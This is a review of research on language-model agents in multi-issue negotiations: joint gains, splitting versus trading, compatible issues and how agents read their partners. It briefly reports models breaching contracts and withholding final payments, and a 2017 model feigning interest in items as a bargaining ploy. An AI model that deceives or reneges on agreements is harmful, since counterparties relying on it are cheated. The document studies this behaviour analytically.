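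The researchers conclude that more capable models create more value. The three companies' flagship models averaged 98.9 percent of the joint gain, their middle tier 96.4 percent and their oldest tier 91.0 percent. But within the oldest tier, Gemini 2.5 Flash captured 98.7 percent, while GPT-4o mini captured 84.6 percent and Qwen2.5-14B 89.8 percent. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-14B are the only two of the nine models without a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering, so the pattern may have more to do with reasoning than with general capability.

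The weaker models also signed contracts that lost money for one side. This happened in 19.2 percent of the oldest tier's negotiations, 0.6 percent of the middle tier's and none of the flagships'. Such losses don't lower the efficiency score if the quantity is right and only the payment is too high.

Delay changes the results much more than capability does. The agents needed 2.98 rounds on average, and the Bayesian benchmark needed 1.25. The discount factors range from 0.4 to 0.9, and both sides see them in the prompt. A gain worth 100 dollars in the first round is worth 81 in the third at a factor of 0.9, and 16 at a factor of 0.4. After discounting, the models kept 66.2 percent of the joint gain and the benchmark kept 96.4 percent. The flagships lost their advantage, keeping 65.3 percent against 65.4 for the oldest tier. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max fell from 98.7 percent to 50.8 because it took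 the most rounds of any model.

The researchers treat the discounted figures as a stress test, because a round between two programs takes seconds and a real company may lose nothing by waiting. The undiscounted figures are the relevant ones for judging whether agents find an efficient deal at all.

In the marketplace tasks that Liu and colleagues use, several terms besides the price affect the size of the gain. Each agent sees pictures of the product and a private list of how much each term is worth to it. On every turn, it must estimate the other side's reservation value and propose a complete contract. No term has a default setting, and a deal is final only when both sides state compatible contracts. A negotiation can last up to 20 rounds, with at most 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments) per response. The same model plays every buyer and every seller.

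When agents reached agreement, they captured an average of between 57 percent of the possible joint gain, for the open-weight model InternVL3-38B, and 67 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came near the frontier most often, but only in about a fifth of its agreements. No model made deals that were both near the frontier and reasonably balanced more than 8.9 percent of the time. The agents stopped after an average of 3.2 to 6.6 rounds, depending on the model, though their contracts could still have been improved.

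Even these shares may overstate the agents' skill, because any agreement includes the difference between the buyer's base value and the seller's base cost, whatever the other terms. If that difference made up half of the largest possible joint gain, a pair with a 60 percent share would have obtained only a fifth of what the service terms could add. The proportion varies from task to task, so the averages don't show how well the agents handled the service terms alone.

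The main score that Liu and colleagues use is harsher than the share of joint gain, since it also rewards an equal division and a quick agreement. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two parties' gains, each divided by the largest joint gain, then a deal in round *t* that leaves neither side worse off earns:

Score = 0.99^(*t* − 1) × (20 + 80 × 4*r*₁*r*₂)

The maximum score is 100, for an efficient and equal deal in the first round. A failed negotiation, or one that leaves either side with a loss, scores about −2.6. In the supply-contract example, splitting every issue down the middle in the first round would score 40, and the (65, 65) contract would score 81. The lopsided (30, 90) contract would score only 20, although it is on the frontier.

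In 40 of the 160 tasks, one buyer faces one seller, with either one product or several. The scores for these tasks and for the larger markets are:

| Model | One buyer, one seller | Several buyers or sellers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 47.3 | 40.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.8 | 35.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.3 | 34.6 |
| InternVL3-38B | 31.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 30.9 | 23.2 |
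| Average | 36.4 | 30.7 |

Larger markets make the task harder, especially for the two open-weight models, but they don't explain the low overall level. Even with only two parties, the average is below what an immediate midpoint split would earn in the supply-contract example. Liu and colleagues also report that Gemini captured 58 percent of the joint gain with two parties and 52 percent in the larger markets, counting failed and loss-making deals as zero.

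The researchers repeated all the tasks with three random seeds, and each model's overall score varied by about one or two points. Gemini's lead of roughly seven points is therefore reliable under this scoring, while GPT-5.4 and Claude, half a point apart, are effectively tied. When the researchers rescored the same contracts as if each additional unit of a service term brought less benefit, Claude moved slightly ahead of Gemini on the product of the two agents' gains. Because the models had negotiated under the original payoffs, the rescoring shows how much the ranking depends on the scoring formula but gives little evidence of how they would bargain with such preferences.

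### When events can upset the contract

All the terms in these tasks come from a list, and a signed contract has a known expected value. Real suppliers face shortages and price changes, which the parties can allow for in the contract. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) has a customer and a caterer negotiate an 11-week contract for pizza, pasta and soup, with five weeks of deliveries and six of payments. The agents write to each other in ordinary language for up to 50 rounds, and a separate model then translates the final text into prices, quantities, dates and conditions. The researchers checked the translations by hand and found no errors.

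The choice of dishes affects the joint gain. In the simplest version, a pizza is worth 12 dollars to the customer and uses 4 dollars of ingredients, so each one adds 8 dollars. The same ingredients would make one pasta and one soup, which together add only 5 dollars. The customer knows only what the dishes are worth to it, and the caterer knows only what the ingredients cost.

The task has six versions, combining three levels of uncertainty with lower or higher values for the customer. At the highest level of uncertainty, a unit of mozzarella costs 1 or 3 dollars with equal probability, anywhere from half to all of an order of ingredients arrives, and up to two units of each ingredient spoil. Only the caterer sees these events as they happen. Neither side can renegotiate after signing the contract.

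Sajja and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, all newer than any model in the other three studies. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself, with three negotiations per pairing in each version. Of the 162 negotiations, 159 ended in agreement.

For the two versions without uncertainty, the researchers found the exact frontier by listing every possible contract. Several of the nine pairings were on or near it, and all nine produced contracts that, on average, left both sides better off than no deal. All nine also did so under low uncertainty. Under high uncertainty, only three pairings benefited both sides on average when values were lower, and seven did when values were higher. Across all versions, 15.1 percent of the signed contracts left at least one side worse off than no deal.

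The frontiers for the uncertain versions are less exact because there were too many possible outcomes to list. The researchers instead sampled contracts and kept those that no other sampled contract dominated. The true frontier may lie farther out, in which case the agents missed more of the possible joint gain than the plots show.

Part of the loss came from clauses that none of the signed contracts contained. A contract can let the caterer replace a pizza with two pastas, carry a missed delivery over to the next week, or accept a smaller payment after a shortfall. Such clauses let the parties promise more without making a breach more likely, so the frontier lies farther out when they are allowed. When the researchers changed the prompt to recommend these clauses, the agents began to include them, but the contracts became hardly any easier to fulfil. The licensing case that Zhu and colleagues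 use also depends on an uncertain event, but its list of terms already includes a bonus payable on approval. Having to think of such a term without a list is closer to inventing an option, which Pruitt counted as a separate route to agreement.

The agents also did worse than a simple program that knew only its own side's information. It lowers its demands as the negotiation goes on and answers each offer with a random variation of that offer that meets its current target. The agents trailed it somewhat in the easy versions and further as uncertainty grew. The comparison slightly favors the program, because the researchers ran it with many targets and plotted the best contracts, while each point for the models is an average of three negotiations. Still, the program's results show that two parties with private information could reach contracts that benefited both, even under high uncertainty.

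These comparisons value a contract as agreed, before either side carries it out. In a separate test with ready-made contracts between a customer and a caterer, the models often broke the contract while their partner was keeping to it. As customers, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 90.0 percent of games, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 44.4 percent and Claude Opus 5 in 27.2 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the last payment after all the food had arrived. Withholding payment moves money from one side to the other without reducing the joint gain. The joint gain does fall when a caterer stops delivering, and as caterers the models broke the contract first in 16.1 to 41.7 percent of games. The prompts told the models only to maximize their own payoff, and adding an instruction not to break the contract first greatly reduced the breaches.

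### Why the levels differ

Three models appear in both the job-offer and supply-chain studies, so we can compare the two tasks while holding the model roughly constant. The table uses verified deals for the job offer and undiscounted figures for the supply chain.

| Model | Job offer | Quantity and payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 98.7% |

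The best and worst of these models are 20 points apart in the job offer task but less than two points apart in the supply chain task. Gemini 2.5 Flash can evidently find a good quantity when it knows the formula, but it misses a quarter of the possible gain when it has to match several terms to two sets of priorities. A high average on the easier task is therefore a poor predictor of performance on the harder one. The two studies also used different prompts and allowed different numbers of rounds, so the type of term may not be the only cause of the difference.

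No model took part in both the job offer and the marketplace tasks. The closest comparison is between Gemini 3 Pro, which reached 95 percent on the job offer, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which reached 67 percent on the marketplace deals. One update is unlikely to have made the model that much worse, so most of the gap probably comes from differences between the experiments. Larger markets can't be the main cause, because Gemini's two-party result is also low. Failed negotiations can't be either, because the 67 percent covers only agreed contracts.

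The published comparisons don't separate the effects of several other differences. The marketplace agents had to get information from pictures. These seem to help on balance, since the two-party score of Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct fell by 5.1 points when Liu and colleagues removed its ability to use them, but a written description might have helped more. The 1,024-token limit had to cover the estimate of the other side, the message and the full contract, which may have left little space to compare packages. Rerunning the same tasks with only the limit raised would show whether it matters.

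The two tasks may also differ in how much of the joint gain is easy to capture. In the marketplace, any agreement captures part of it, while in the job offer that Zhu and colleagues use, the gain depends on the combination of salary, location and the other terms. Measuring the joint gain from a random acceptable deal on each task would show how much this difference matters.

Pairing a model with itself could raise or lower the joint gain. Two copies may understand each other's proposals unusually well. They may also make the same guess about what a reasonable contract looks like and settle on it quickly, as Claude Opus 4.5 may have done at 80 percent. Zhu and colleagues paired different models, but their rankings measure how much each model claimed, not the joint gain. Sajja and colleagues plotted the value of deals between different models, which make up six of their nine pairings, but they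 ran only three negotiations per pairing in each version, too few to show reliably whether a model does better with a copy of itself or with a different model.

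## Trading across issues versus splitting each one

Negotiators can miss joint gain by settling every issue near the middle, trading in the wrong direction, or stopping halfway through a good trade. They can also miss it when one side gives way on everything. The share of joint gain captured doesn't distinguish these cases, so researchers who want to know whether models split each issue have to look at where each one settled.

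### What each looks like in the contract

An opposed issue is one on which the two sides want opposite outcomes. In logrolling, the side that values an opposed issue more gets close to what it wants on that issue, as with fast delivery and a short warranty in the supply contract. Splitting settles every opposed issue near the middle.

Equal payoffs don't reveal which of these happened. Splitting all three issues gives (50, 50) and the best trade gives (70, 70), and both are perfectly equal. Knowing the exact payoffs helps, but it may not be enough. These three contracts all give each side 50 points:

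| Delivery, toward the buyer | Warranty, toward the buyer | Start date | Buyer | Seller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halfway | Halfway | Middle | 50 | 50 |
| Two thirds | One third | Latest | 50 | 50 |
| One third | Two thirds | Earliest | 50 | 50 |

The parties split each issue only in the first agreement. In the second, they made a third of the available trade between delivery and warranty, then chose a date that neither wanted, which wiped out the gain. In the third, they chose the right date, but each party conceded on whichever of delivery and warranty it valued more.

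A direct test would measure where each issue's settlement falls on a scale *t*, from 0 at the ideal of the side that cares less about the issue to 1 at the ideal of the side that cares more. Splitting puts *t* near one half on every issue, and logrolling puts it near 1. The test would exclude issues that matter equally to both sides, because settling those in the middle wastes nothing.

The average of *t* is still not enough to identify a split. If the buyer wins both delivery and warranty, *t* is 1 on delivery and 0 on warranty, so it averages one half, just as in a split. The test therefore also needs the average distance of *t* from one half, which is 0 for a split and one half when one side wins both issues. A settlement in the middle can also have more than one cause, since agents who meet halfway between their opening offers will settle there whenever those offers were equally extreme.

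### A two-issue experiment

A design from August 2026 comes close to the simplest possible version of this test. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, have two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. Agent 1 gets 2 points for each unit of A and 1 for each unit of B. Agent 2's values are the reverse. If agent 1 receives *a* units of A and *b* units of B, then:

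Joint payoff = (2*a* + *b*) + (100 − *a*) + 2(100 − *b*) = 300 + *a* − *b*

The best division gives all of A to agent 1 and all of B to agent 2, for 400 points. An even split of both goods gives 300, or 75 percent of the best.

| Agent 1's share of A and B | Payoffs | Joint payoff | Average *t* | Average distance of *t* from ½ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 and 50 | 150, 150 | 300 | 0.5 | 0 |
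| 100 and 100 | 300, 0 | 300 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60 and 40 | 160, 160 | 320 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 100 and 0 | 200, 200 | 400 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 100 | 100, 100 | 200 | 0 | 0.5 |

The joint payoff depends only on the difference between *a* and *b*. A total of 300 therefore means the agents made no net trade, whether one of them got 50, 70, or 100 percent of both goods.

Albayaydh and Zhao chose these values because they expected models to settle on the even split. They ran the experiment on only two models, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, both much weaker than the leading models of 2026. Each model negotiated with a copy of itself 30 times in each of three conditions. In the free-conversation condition, the researchers asked the agents for a division both found acceptable and didn't suggest looking for trades. In the other two, agents had to state their proposed share of each good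 in a fixed format, and in one of these a program also checked every message against the rules. The averages below cover only negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free conversation | 75.3% | 76.1% |
| Fixed format | 75.8% | 83.5% |
| Fixed format with checks | 78.2% | 82.8% |

The free-conversation averages are almost exactly what an even split would earn, but the agents may not have split the issues evenly, since one-sided deals or a mixture of good and bad trades would produce the same total. Albayaydh and Zhao varied the valuations across ten versions of the task, and an even split is worth 75 percent of the best total only in the version they spell out. The value of the free-conversation deals varied considerably, with standard deviations of 9 to 10 percentage points, although the changing valuations may account for some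 of that.

The few settlements they quote come from an audit of three conversations with Llama 3.1 8B that their software had marked as failures. In one, the agents had agreed to give one side 60 units of A and 40 of B. In another, they had agreed on 57 and 43. The third mentioned a 62/38 split, but the agent had accepted its own proposal, so there was no clear deal. If the agent that got more of A also valued A more, the two agreed divisions are small trades in the right direction, worth 320 and 314 points at the values given above. The logs don't record which valuations applied, so the trades could also have gone the wrong way.

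Llama 4 Scout's average rose by about seven points, to 83.5 percent, when it stated a share for each good. Chance wouldn't easily explain a rise that large, so the format seems to have helped. With the valuations in the table above, 83.5 percent would amount to about a third of the possible trade. Llama 3.1 8B hardly improved, so the format alone isn't enough to make a model trade.

In their discussion, Albayaydh and Zhao write that agents default to an even split because it sounds fair. They don't report how the agents divided each good across the experiment, so this is a conjecture.

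### Books, hats and balls

Researchers have much more data on a game called Deal or No Deal. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) adapted it from an earlier negotiation exercise. Two players divide five to seven objects of three types (books, hats and balls). Each player has a private value for each type, and the whole collection is worth 10 points to each. Every type is worth something to at least one player, and some are worth something to both, so the players can't both get 10. They chat until one signals a deal, and then each separately enters the division. If the entries conflict, both get nothing. They may also give up after ten turns, which is worth zero.

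Lewis and colleagues paid online workers 15 cents per conversation, plus 5 cents for a maximum score, and collected 5,808 conversations. The workers reached agreement 80.1 percent of the time, and 76.9 percent of their agreements were on the Pareto frontier.

One printed conversation between a person and a trained model shows logrolling in this game. There were three books, three hats and one ball. A book was worth 2 points to the person and 1 to the model, a hat was worth 1 to the person and 2 to the model, and the ball was worth 1 to each. The model offered the person one book and the ball. The person instead proposed taking all three books and leaving everything else to the model, which accepted. The person got 6 points and the model got 7. Dividing every type evenly, if that were possible, would have given them 5 each.

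In another conversation, only the two hats were worth anything to the model, at 5 points each. It first asked for the four books as well, then conceded them in return for the hats. It got 10 points and the person got 6. The deal looks like a sincere trade because every object went to someone who valued it, but the model had only pretended to want the books. Finding out how negotiators arrived at a trade requires reading their messages, since the final allocation shows only whether they traded.

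The imitation model in the same study is an early example of a negotiator that usually reached agreement but often missed the frontier. Lewis and colleagues trained a small neural network to copy what the workers wrote, and found that it compromised too readily. When two copies negotiated, they agreed 87.9 percent of the time, more often than people did, and each side averaged 6.2 points per deal. But only 49.6 percent of their deals were on the frontier. Reinforcement learning later raised that rate. The published figures don't show whether the copies had divided each type of object evenly or given objects to the side that valued them less.

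Deal or No Deal is also rather poorly suited to detecting splits. Players can't divide a single book, and they can split three hats no more evenly than two and one. With one book, one hat and three balls, there are only 16 possible divisions, so a pair can reach the frontier with much less searching than in a five-issue scenario.

### Models from 2024 on the same game

In *Game-theoretic LLM*, Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and o1 on Deal or No Deal. They chose the 50 cases in which the two players' values were most similar, and reported results for the 44 that allowed an envy-free division, in which neither player would rather have the other's share. The full set of items is worth 10 points to each player, so in an envy-free division each gets at least 5.

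Hua and colleagues appear to count a failed negotiation as missing the frontier and scoring zero points. The table therefore also gives the frontier rate and total points for agreed deals alone, calculated by dividing their figures by the agreement rate.

| Negotiators | Agreed | On frontier, all cases | On frontier, agreed deals | Envy-free, all cases | Total points per agreed deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
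| People | 68% | 43% | 63% | 45% | 9.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 70% | 74% | 70% | 11.6 |
| o1 | 75% | 45% | 61% | 48% | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 41% | 64% | 39% | 11.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48% | 36% | 76% | 27% | 11.9 |

Over all cases, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus reached the frontier less often than people did, although Hua and colleagues write that all the models did better than people. Claude 3 Opus had the lowest rate of all because more than half of its negotiations ended without a deal. The deals it did reach were more likely to be on the frontier than any other model's, but 21 deals are too few to establish a ranking.

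The last column is the most relevant to splitting. Dividing every type evenly would give each side 5 points, or 10 in total, whatever the players' values. Giving each object away by coin toss would also average 10. The best envy-free divisions averaged 12.48. The models' deals averaged 11.2 to 11.9, so they captured very roughly half to three quarters of what trading could add to an even split. These fractions may be too high, because the cases in which the models agreed may have offered larger gains than the rest. Still, models that simply split everything could not have averaged well above 10. The people averaged 9.7, no better than an even split.

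The choice of cases affects these comparisons. Hua and colleagues call cases with similar valuations difficult because both players want the same objects. In the 13 cases with the most similar valuations, people agreed 54 percent of the time and reached an envy-free deal 31 percent of the time. In a wider group of 217 cases, which included less similar valuations, they agreed 74 percent of the time and reached an envy-free deal 68 percent of the time.

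The frontier rate was nearly the same in both groups, at 54 percent in the small one and 55 percent in the large one. Agreement was harder to reach when values were similar, but an inefficient agreement was also less likely. All seven deals in the small group were on the frontier, compared with 75 percent of the deals in the large group. If two players value every object identically, there is nothing to trade and every division is efficient. A test of logrolling should therefore select cases in which the players' values differ sharply, whereas Hua and colleagues selected cases in which they were similar.

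They also gave the models a workflow, a fixed series of steps based on game theory. The agent starts by treating every possible set of values for the other player as equally likely. It then looks for the division that earns it the most points among those that might be envy-free. If the other player refuses, the agent gives more weight to values that would explain the refusal and tries again. A player might refuse because the division is unfair to it, or because it hopes for a fair one that gives it more points.

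When both sides followed the workflow, they reached a deal in every case. The frontier rate rose to 91 percent for Claude 3 Opus, 86 percent for GPT-4o and 80 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and total points reached 12.1 to 12.3 out of a maximum of 12.48. Claude 3 Opus improved mostly by closing more deals. Its frontier rate rose by 55 percentage points over all cases, but by only 15 among agreed deals. Hua and colleagues left out o1 because of its cost and because it had done poorly with workflows in early trials.

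An approximate idea of the other player's values can be enough to find the best division, because different sets of values often lead to the same one. With Claude 3 Opus, the agent made the best deals even though it had ruled out the other player's true values 20 percent of the time.

One of the workflow conversations shows why issues with equal weights need separate treatment. Two copies of Claude 3 Opus were dividing two books, three hats and two balls. One side had no use for the balls, the other cared little about the books, and both wanted the hats. They gave the books to one side and the balls to the other, then split the hats two to one. A measure that counted every split item type as a failure to trade would penalize this deal for the hats.

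The workflow helped less when only one side used it. That side aimed for divisions the other could consider fair, and with all three models it got fewer points than its partner. Hua and colleagues conclude that two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better without the workflow whatever the other does. Their argument relies on a payoff of 5.07 points, but their main results list that payoff as 5.70. With the higher figure, one of the agents would do slightly better by keeping the workflow when the other drops it.

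### Later experiments with divided items

Later studies of item division have mostly measured which agent wins or how fair the outcome is. In a 2025 workshop paper, *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues treat the choice of a negotiating model as a move in a larger game. They estimate how well each agent does against every other and look for an equilibrium, a mix of agents from which nobody would gain by switching. They test nine model variants, along with agents trained by reinforcement learning and simple programmed agents.

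OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o gave the best combination of total payoff and fairness, and were the hardest to exploit. The Gemini and Claude models showed weaknesses against Tough, a rigid programmed strategy. Like an agent that splits every item, one that gives way to a stubborn partner on every item misses trades, but its deals look nothing like an even division. More strategic guidance in the prompt reduced obvious mistakes, which suggests that some of the models' failures depend on how researchers describe the task.

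*MASTraceBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) includes a similar game among its six tasks for teams of agents. Two sides, each with private values for a pool of items, take turns proposing a complete division for up to ten rounds. Each round of delay reduces payoffs by 5 percent, and both sides get nothing if they fail to agree. All the agents run on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025. The researchers ran each of 100 combinations of items and values twice, so that each side opened once.

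The score is one side's payoff as a percentage of what it would get by taking everything. Single agents playing against each other averaged 41.0, less than the 50 each side would get from an even split in the first round. We can't tell why from the score alone, because an even split in the fifth round would also earn about 41, as would first-round deals worth 55 percent to each side if a quarter of negotiations failed.

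Replacing the single agent on one side with a team raised that side's score by at most 4.2 points, to 45.2. In the best method, three copies of the model break their proposals into separate claims and check one another's claims before choosing an offer. *MASTraceBench* doesn't report how the opponent's payoff changed, so the increase could have come from better trades or from taking a larger share of the same total gain.

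The prompt makes the results still harder to interpret. It tells each agent that "every point the opponent gets is a point you didn't get." That is false whenever the two sides value items differently, and an agent that believed it would have no reason to look for joint gains. But the same prompt also encourages some trading, because it advises agents to infer what the other side values and to claim items that matter little to that side.

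### How strong is the case for splitting?

There is very little direct evidence that language models split each issue. For the experiment best suited to detecting this, the only published record of individual settlements is a few sentences from three conversations with a small model. Those sentences include two clear agreements, both slightly off the middle. The averages near 75 percent are consistent with splitting, but also with other patterns. The totals Hua and colleagues report are evidence against constant splitting, at least for four models from 2024 on a game with few possible divisions.

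The evidence that models miss trades is far stronger than the evidence of how they miss them. In the job-offer negotiations of the previous section, for instance, Claude Opus 4.5 reliably got about 80 percent of the joint gain. It could have reached that average by compromising on each term or by making the same incomplete trade every time.

To distinguish trading across issues from splitting each one, researchers would need to publish the final setting of every issue in every deal, along with both sides' points for it. Albayaydh and Zhao report averages but not the individual settlements, and Hua and colleagues report rates and totals. Opening offers would also help, since they show whether a middle settlement came from meeting halfway. Results for each scenario would help too, because an average across scenarios combines those with a lot to trade and those with almost nothing to trade.

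Much of this may need no new experiments. Lewis and colleagues released their conversations and outcomes, so anyone can calculate how often people divided a type of item that one side valued more. The five-issue scenarios in *Mind or Message?* would be better for studying newer models, because its researchers could calculate *t* for the two unequally weighted issues in every deal.

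## Issues on which both sides want the same thing

When both sides want the same outcome on an issue, neither has to concede anything, whereas trading across issues requires each side to give something up. These compatible issues therefore show whether negotiators notice a shared interest. *Mind or Message?* has the most detailed evidence on this. Its agents nearly always reached a deal but missed the shared interest about three times out of four.

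### Why a compatible issue is a sharp test

In the supply contract, the buyer and the seller both want the earliest start date. An agent that cares only about its own payoff and never concedes on the date will therefore get the best date for both sides. If the agents settle on a later date, hard bargaining over the date can't be the reason.

Bluffing is the one exception. The seller might pretend to want a late start so that it can later "give in" in exchange for better warranty terms. If the buyer believes this and offers a date in the middle, they may settle on a date neither wanted. Researchers can check for this by comparing agents allowed to mislead with agents told to be honest.

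Passing the test is weaker evidence about an agent's negotiating ability than failing it. An agent that stubbornly demands its ideal outcome on every issue will get the compatible issue right without knowing anything about its partner. The test also doesn't involve logrolling, so an agent could pass it and still be poor at trading concessions across issues.

### People assume conflict too

*Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) reports two studies of what people believe about the other side's interests. Most people began by expecting those interests to be completely opposed to their own. During the talks they learned, mostly in the first few minutes, that both sides could gain, and those who learned this early earned more than those who learned it late. But a substantial number never realized that they and the other side wanted the same thing on some issue, and they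 agreed to terms that were worse for both sides than they could have had. In a companion chapter, Thompson and Hastie (1990) conclude that a mistaken belief at the start need not hurt a negotiator who corrects it early.

Bazerman (2003), in *The Mythical Fixed Pie*, describes one of Thompson's simulations, which had eight issues, two of them compatible. In it, 39 percent of pairs failed to agree on the outcome both sides preferred for at least one of the two compatible issues. Some pairs may have missed both, so the average miss rate per issue was between 19.5 and 39 percent. Even negotiators who did agree on the outcome both sides preferred often thought they had beaten the other side on that issue. Bazerman also quotes a Cold War congressman, Floyd Spence, who reasoned that if an arms treaty was in the Russians' interest, it couldn't be in America's.

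In *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, Thompson and Hrebec (1996) reviewed 32 experiments and found that people sometimes settle for an outcome that is worse for both sides even when they know that their interests are compatible.

Psychologists distinguish this mistake, the incompatibility error, from the more familiar fixed-pie error, in which negotiators treat partly opposed interests as completely opposed. A buyer makes the fixed-pie error by assuming that the seller cares about delivery as much as it does, so that neither can gain from a trade. It makes the incompatibility error by assuming that the seller wants a late start when both want an early one. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, call the failure to see fully compatible interests the more dramatic of the two. Thompson and Hastie found that the two errors appear to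 be unrelated, so correcting one may not correct the other.

### What happened in 160 negotiations

Li and colleagues wrote 40 five-issue scenarios. Agents from two model families negotiated each scenario four times, for a total of 160 negotiations. Each family played each role twice, once with instructions to be honest and once with permission to mislead.

The agents reached agreement in 96.2 percent of negotiations (154), after an average of 5.94 turns. No agent broke the rules of the exchange. The table compares their deals with a random acceptable deal in the same scenario.

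| Measure | Agents' deals | Random acceptable deal | Difference, in points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the Pareto frontier | 0.7% | 1.1% | −0.4 (−1.1 to 0.9) |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% | −3.7 (−5.1 to −2.4) |
| Compatible issue at its best level | 23.4% | 24.8% | −1.5 (−8.0 to 5.6) |

Some of the differences don't match the first two columns exactly because of rounding.

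The frontier rate of 0.7 percent represents a single deal. Only about one in ninety acceptable packages lies on the frontier, so picking among them at random 154 times would have produced one or two such deals. The joint value lost is more informative. The agents beat the random baseline on that measure, but they recovered only about 15 percent of the value lost in a random acceptable deal.

The agents missed the best level of the compatible issue in 118 of the 154 deals (76.6 percent), which was enough to put each of those deals off the frontier. Of the other 36 deals, 35 were still off the frontier, so the agents must have missed a worthwhile trade on the other issues. Noticing the shared interest would therefore have improved most of the deals but made few of them efficient.

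In each of the 118 deals with a miss, the agent that proposed the final package asked for less than it could have had on an issue where both agents wanted more. Changing that one term would have raised both agents' payoffs. The partner could have proposed the change in a counteroffer but accepted the package instead. Li and colleagues don't trace how the offers on this issue developed, so we can't tell whether the agents opened with a compromise or moved to one from a better offer.

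Agents could match the random baseline without choosing at random, for example by noticing the shared interest in a quarter of negotiations and settling near the middle in the rest. The measure also counts a near miss, such as a start date one level too late, the same as the worst possible date.

Deception explains little of the loss. Agents told to be honest lost 19.5 percent of the joint value, nearly as much as the 21.6 percent lost by agents allowed to mislead. The 2.1-point difference has an interval from −0.8 to 4.8, so it could be zero. This comparison covers all five issues together, so it doesn't entirely rule out bluffing over the compatible one.

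These agents seem to have done much worse than the people in Thompson's simulation, who missed each compatible issue at most 39 percent of the time. The comparison is loose, because the human exercise had more issues and the number of levels affects how often a pair picks the best one by luck. The result may not extend to the strongest models, since pairs of GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro agents captured at least 95 percent of the joint gain in Zhu and colleagues' job-offer negotiation, which also contains some shared interests.

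### What the agents understood about each other

To find out whether the agents had understood their partners, Li and colleagues saved the transcript of every negotiation and asked a model questions about it, which they call probes. The model read each transcript from each side's position under nine conditions, for a total of 2,880 readings. In most conditions, it saw the list of issues, a private table of points and the full transcript. It had to name the partner's top priority, rank and weight all five issues, list any compatible issues, and estimate the partner's reservation value. Because the transcript never changes, differences in the model's answers between conditions can't come from new evidence about the partner.

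| What the reader saw | Top priority correct | Compatible issue identified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negotiator's position | 51.2% | 36.9% |
| Outsider's position | 53.8% | 35.0% |
| Outsider whose priorities match the partner's | 66.6% | 34.1% |
| Outsider with the opposite priorities | 51.6% | 35.3% |
| Partner's messages reworded to be assertive | 52.5% | 36.2% |
| Partner's messages reworded to be accommodating | 47.2% | 39.4% |
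| Partner described as senior | 52.8% | 34.1% |
| Partner described as junior | 52.8% | 34.1% |

From the negotiator's position, the reader correctly named the partner's top priority 51.2 percent of the time. Guessing among five issues would give 20 percent, so the reader had learned something from the conversation. Its rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.491 with the true ones, so it ordered about three quarters of the pairs of issues correctly.

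The reader was worse at judging what the partner would settle for. Every reservation value was 30 points out of 100, but its estimates were off by an average of 22.9 points. Most were probably too high, at around 53. When the researchers described the partner as senior instead of junior, the average estimate rose by 1.10 points and the average error by 1.09, which is consistent with estimates that were already too high. An agent relying on such estimates would treat many acceptable deals as out of reach. The reader's stated confidence did not help identify errors, averaging 0.537 when it had the top priority right and 0.520 when it had it wrong.

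The reader did about equally well from the negotiator's position and the outsider's. In *They saw a negotiation*, by contrast, human observers with no side in a negotiation detected compatible interests more often than the negotiators did. But the outsider in the model experiment has its own table of points and a stake in similar deals, so it isn't neutral in the way those observers were. A reader with no table would match them more closely.

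### Reading one's own priorities into the partner

The largest effect came from changing the outsider's table. In one condition, the outsider's priorities were the same as those of the partner it was reading about. In another, they ran the opposite way. The outsider had no part in the negotiation, so changing its table didn't make anyone's behavior in the transcript look inconsistent. (If the researchers had changed a negotiator's own table, its earlier offers might no longer have made sense.)

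The reader named the partner's top priority correctly 66.6 percent of the time when its own priorities matched the partner's and 51.6 percent when they didn't, a difference of 15 points (interval 10.9 to 19.1). A reader relying only on the transcript would give the same answer in both conditions. Assuming that the partner is like itself would lead the reader to the right answer when their priorities are the same and to the wrong one when they are opposite. Li and colleagues therefore conclude that the reader projects its own priorities onto the partner when the evidence is unclear.

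The projection is only partial. A reader that copied its own table would have been right every time in the matching condition and wrong every time in the other. Compared with the outsider's ordinary table, opposite priorities lowered accuracy by only two points, while matching priorities raised it by 13. One likely reason is that the ordinary table already had a different top priority from the partner's, so projection was lowering accuracy before the researchers changed anything.

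In these scenarios, the two negotiators never have the same top priority, so an agent that guesses its partner's from its own will guess wrong. It can correct the mistake only by paying attention to what the partner says and offers. Using one's own preferences as a guide can be reasonable in other settings, such as choosing a restaurant for a stranger.

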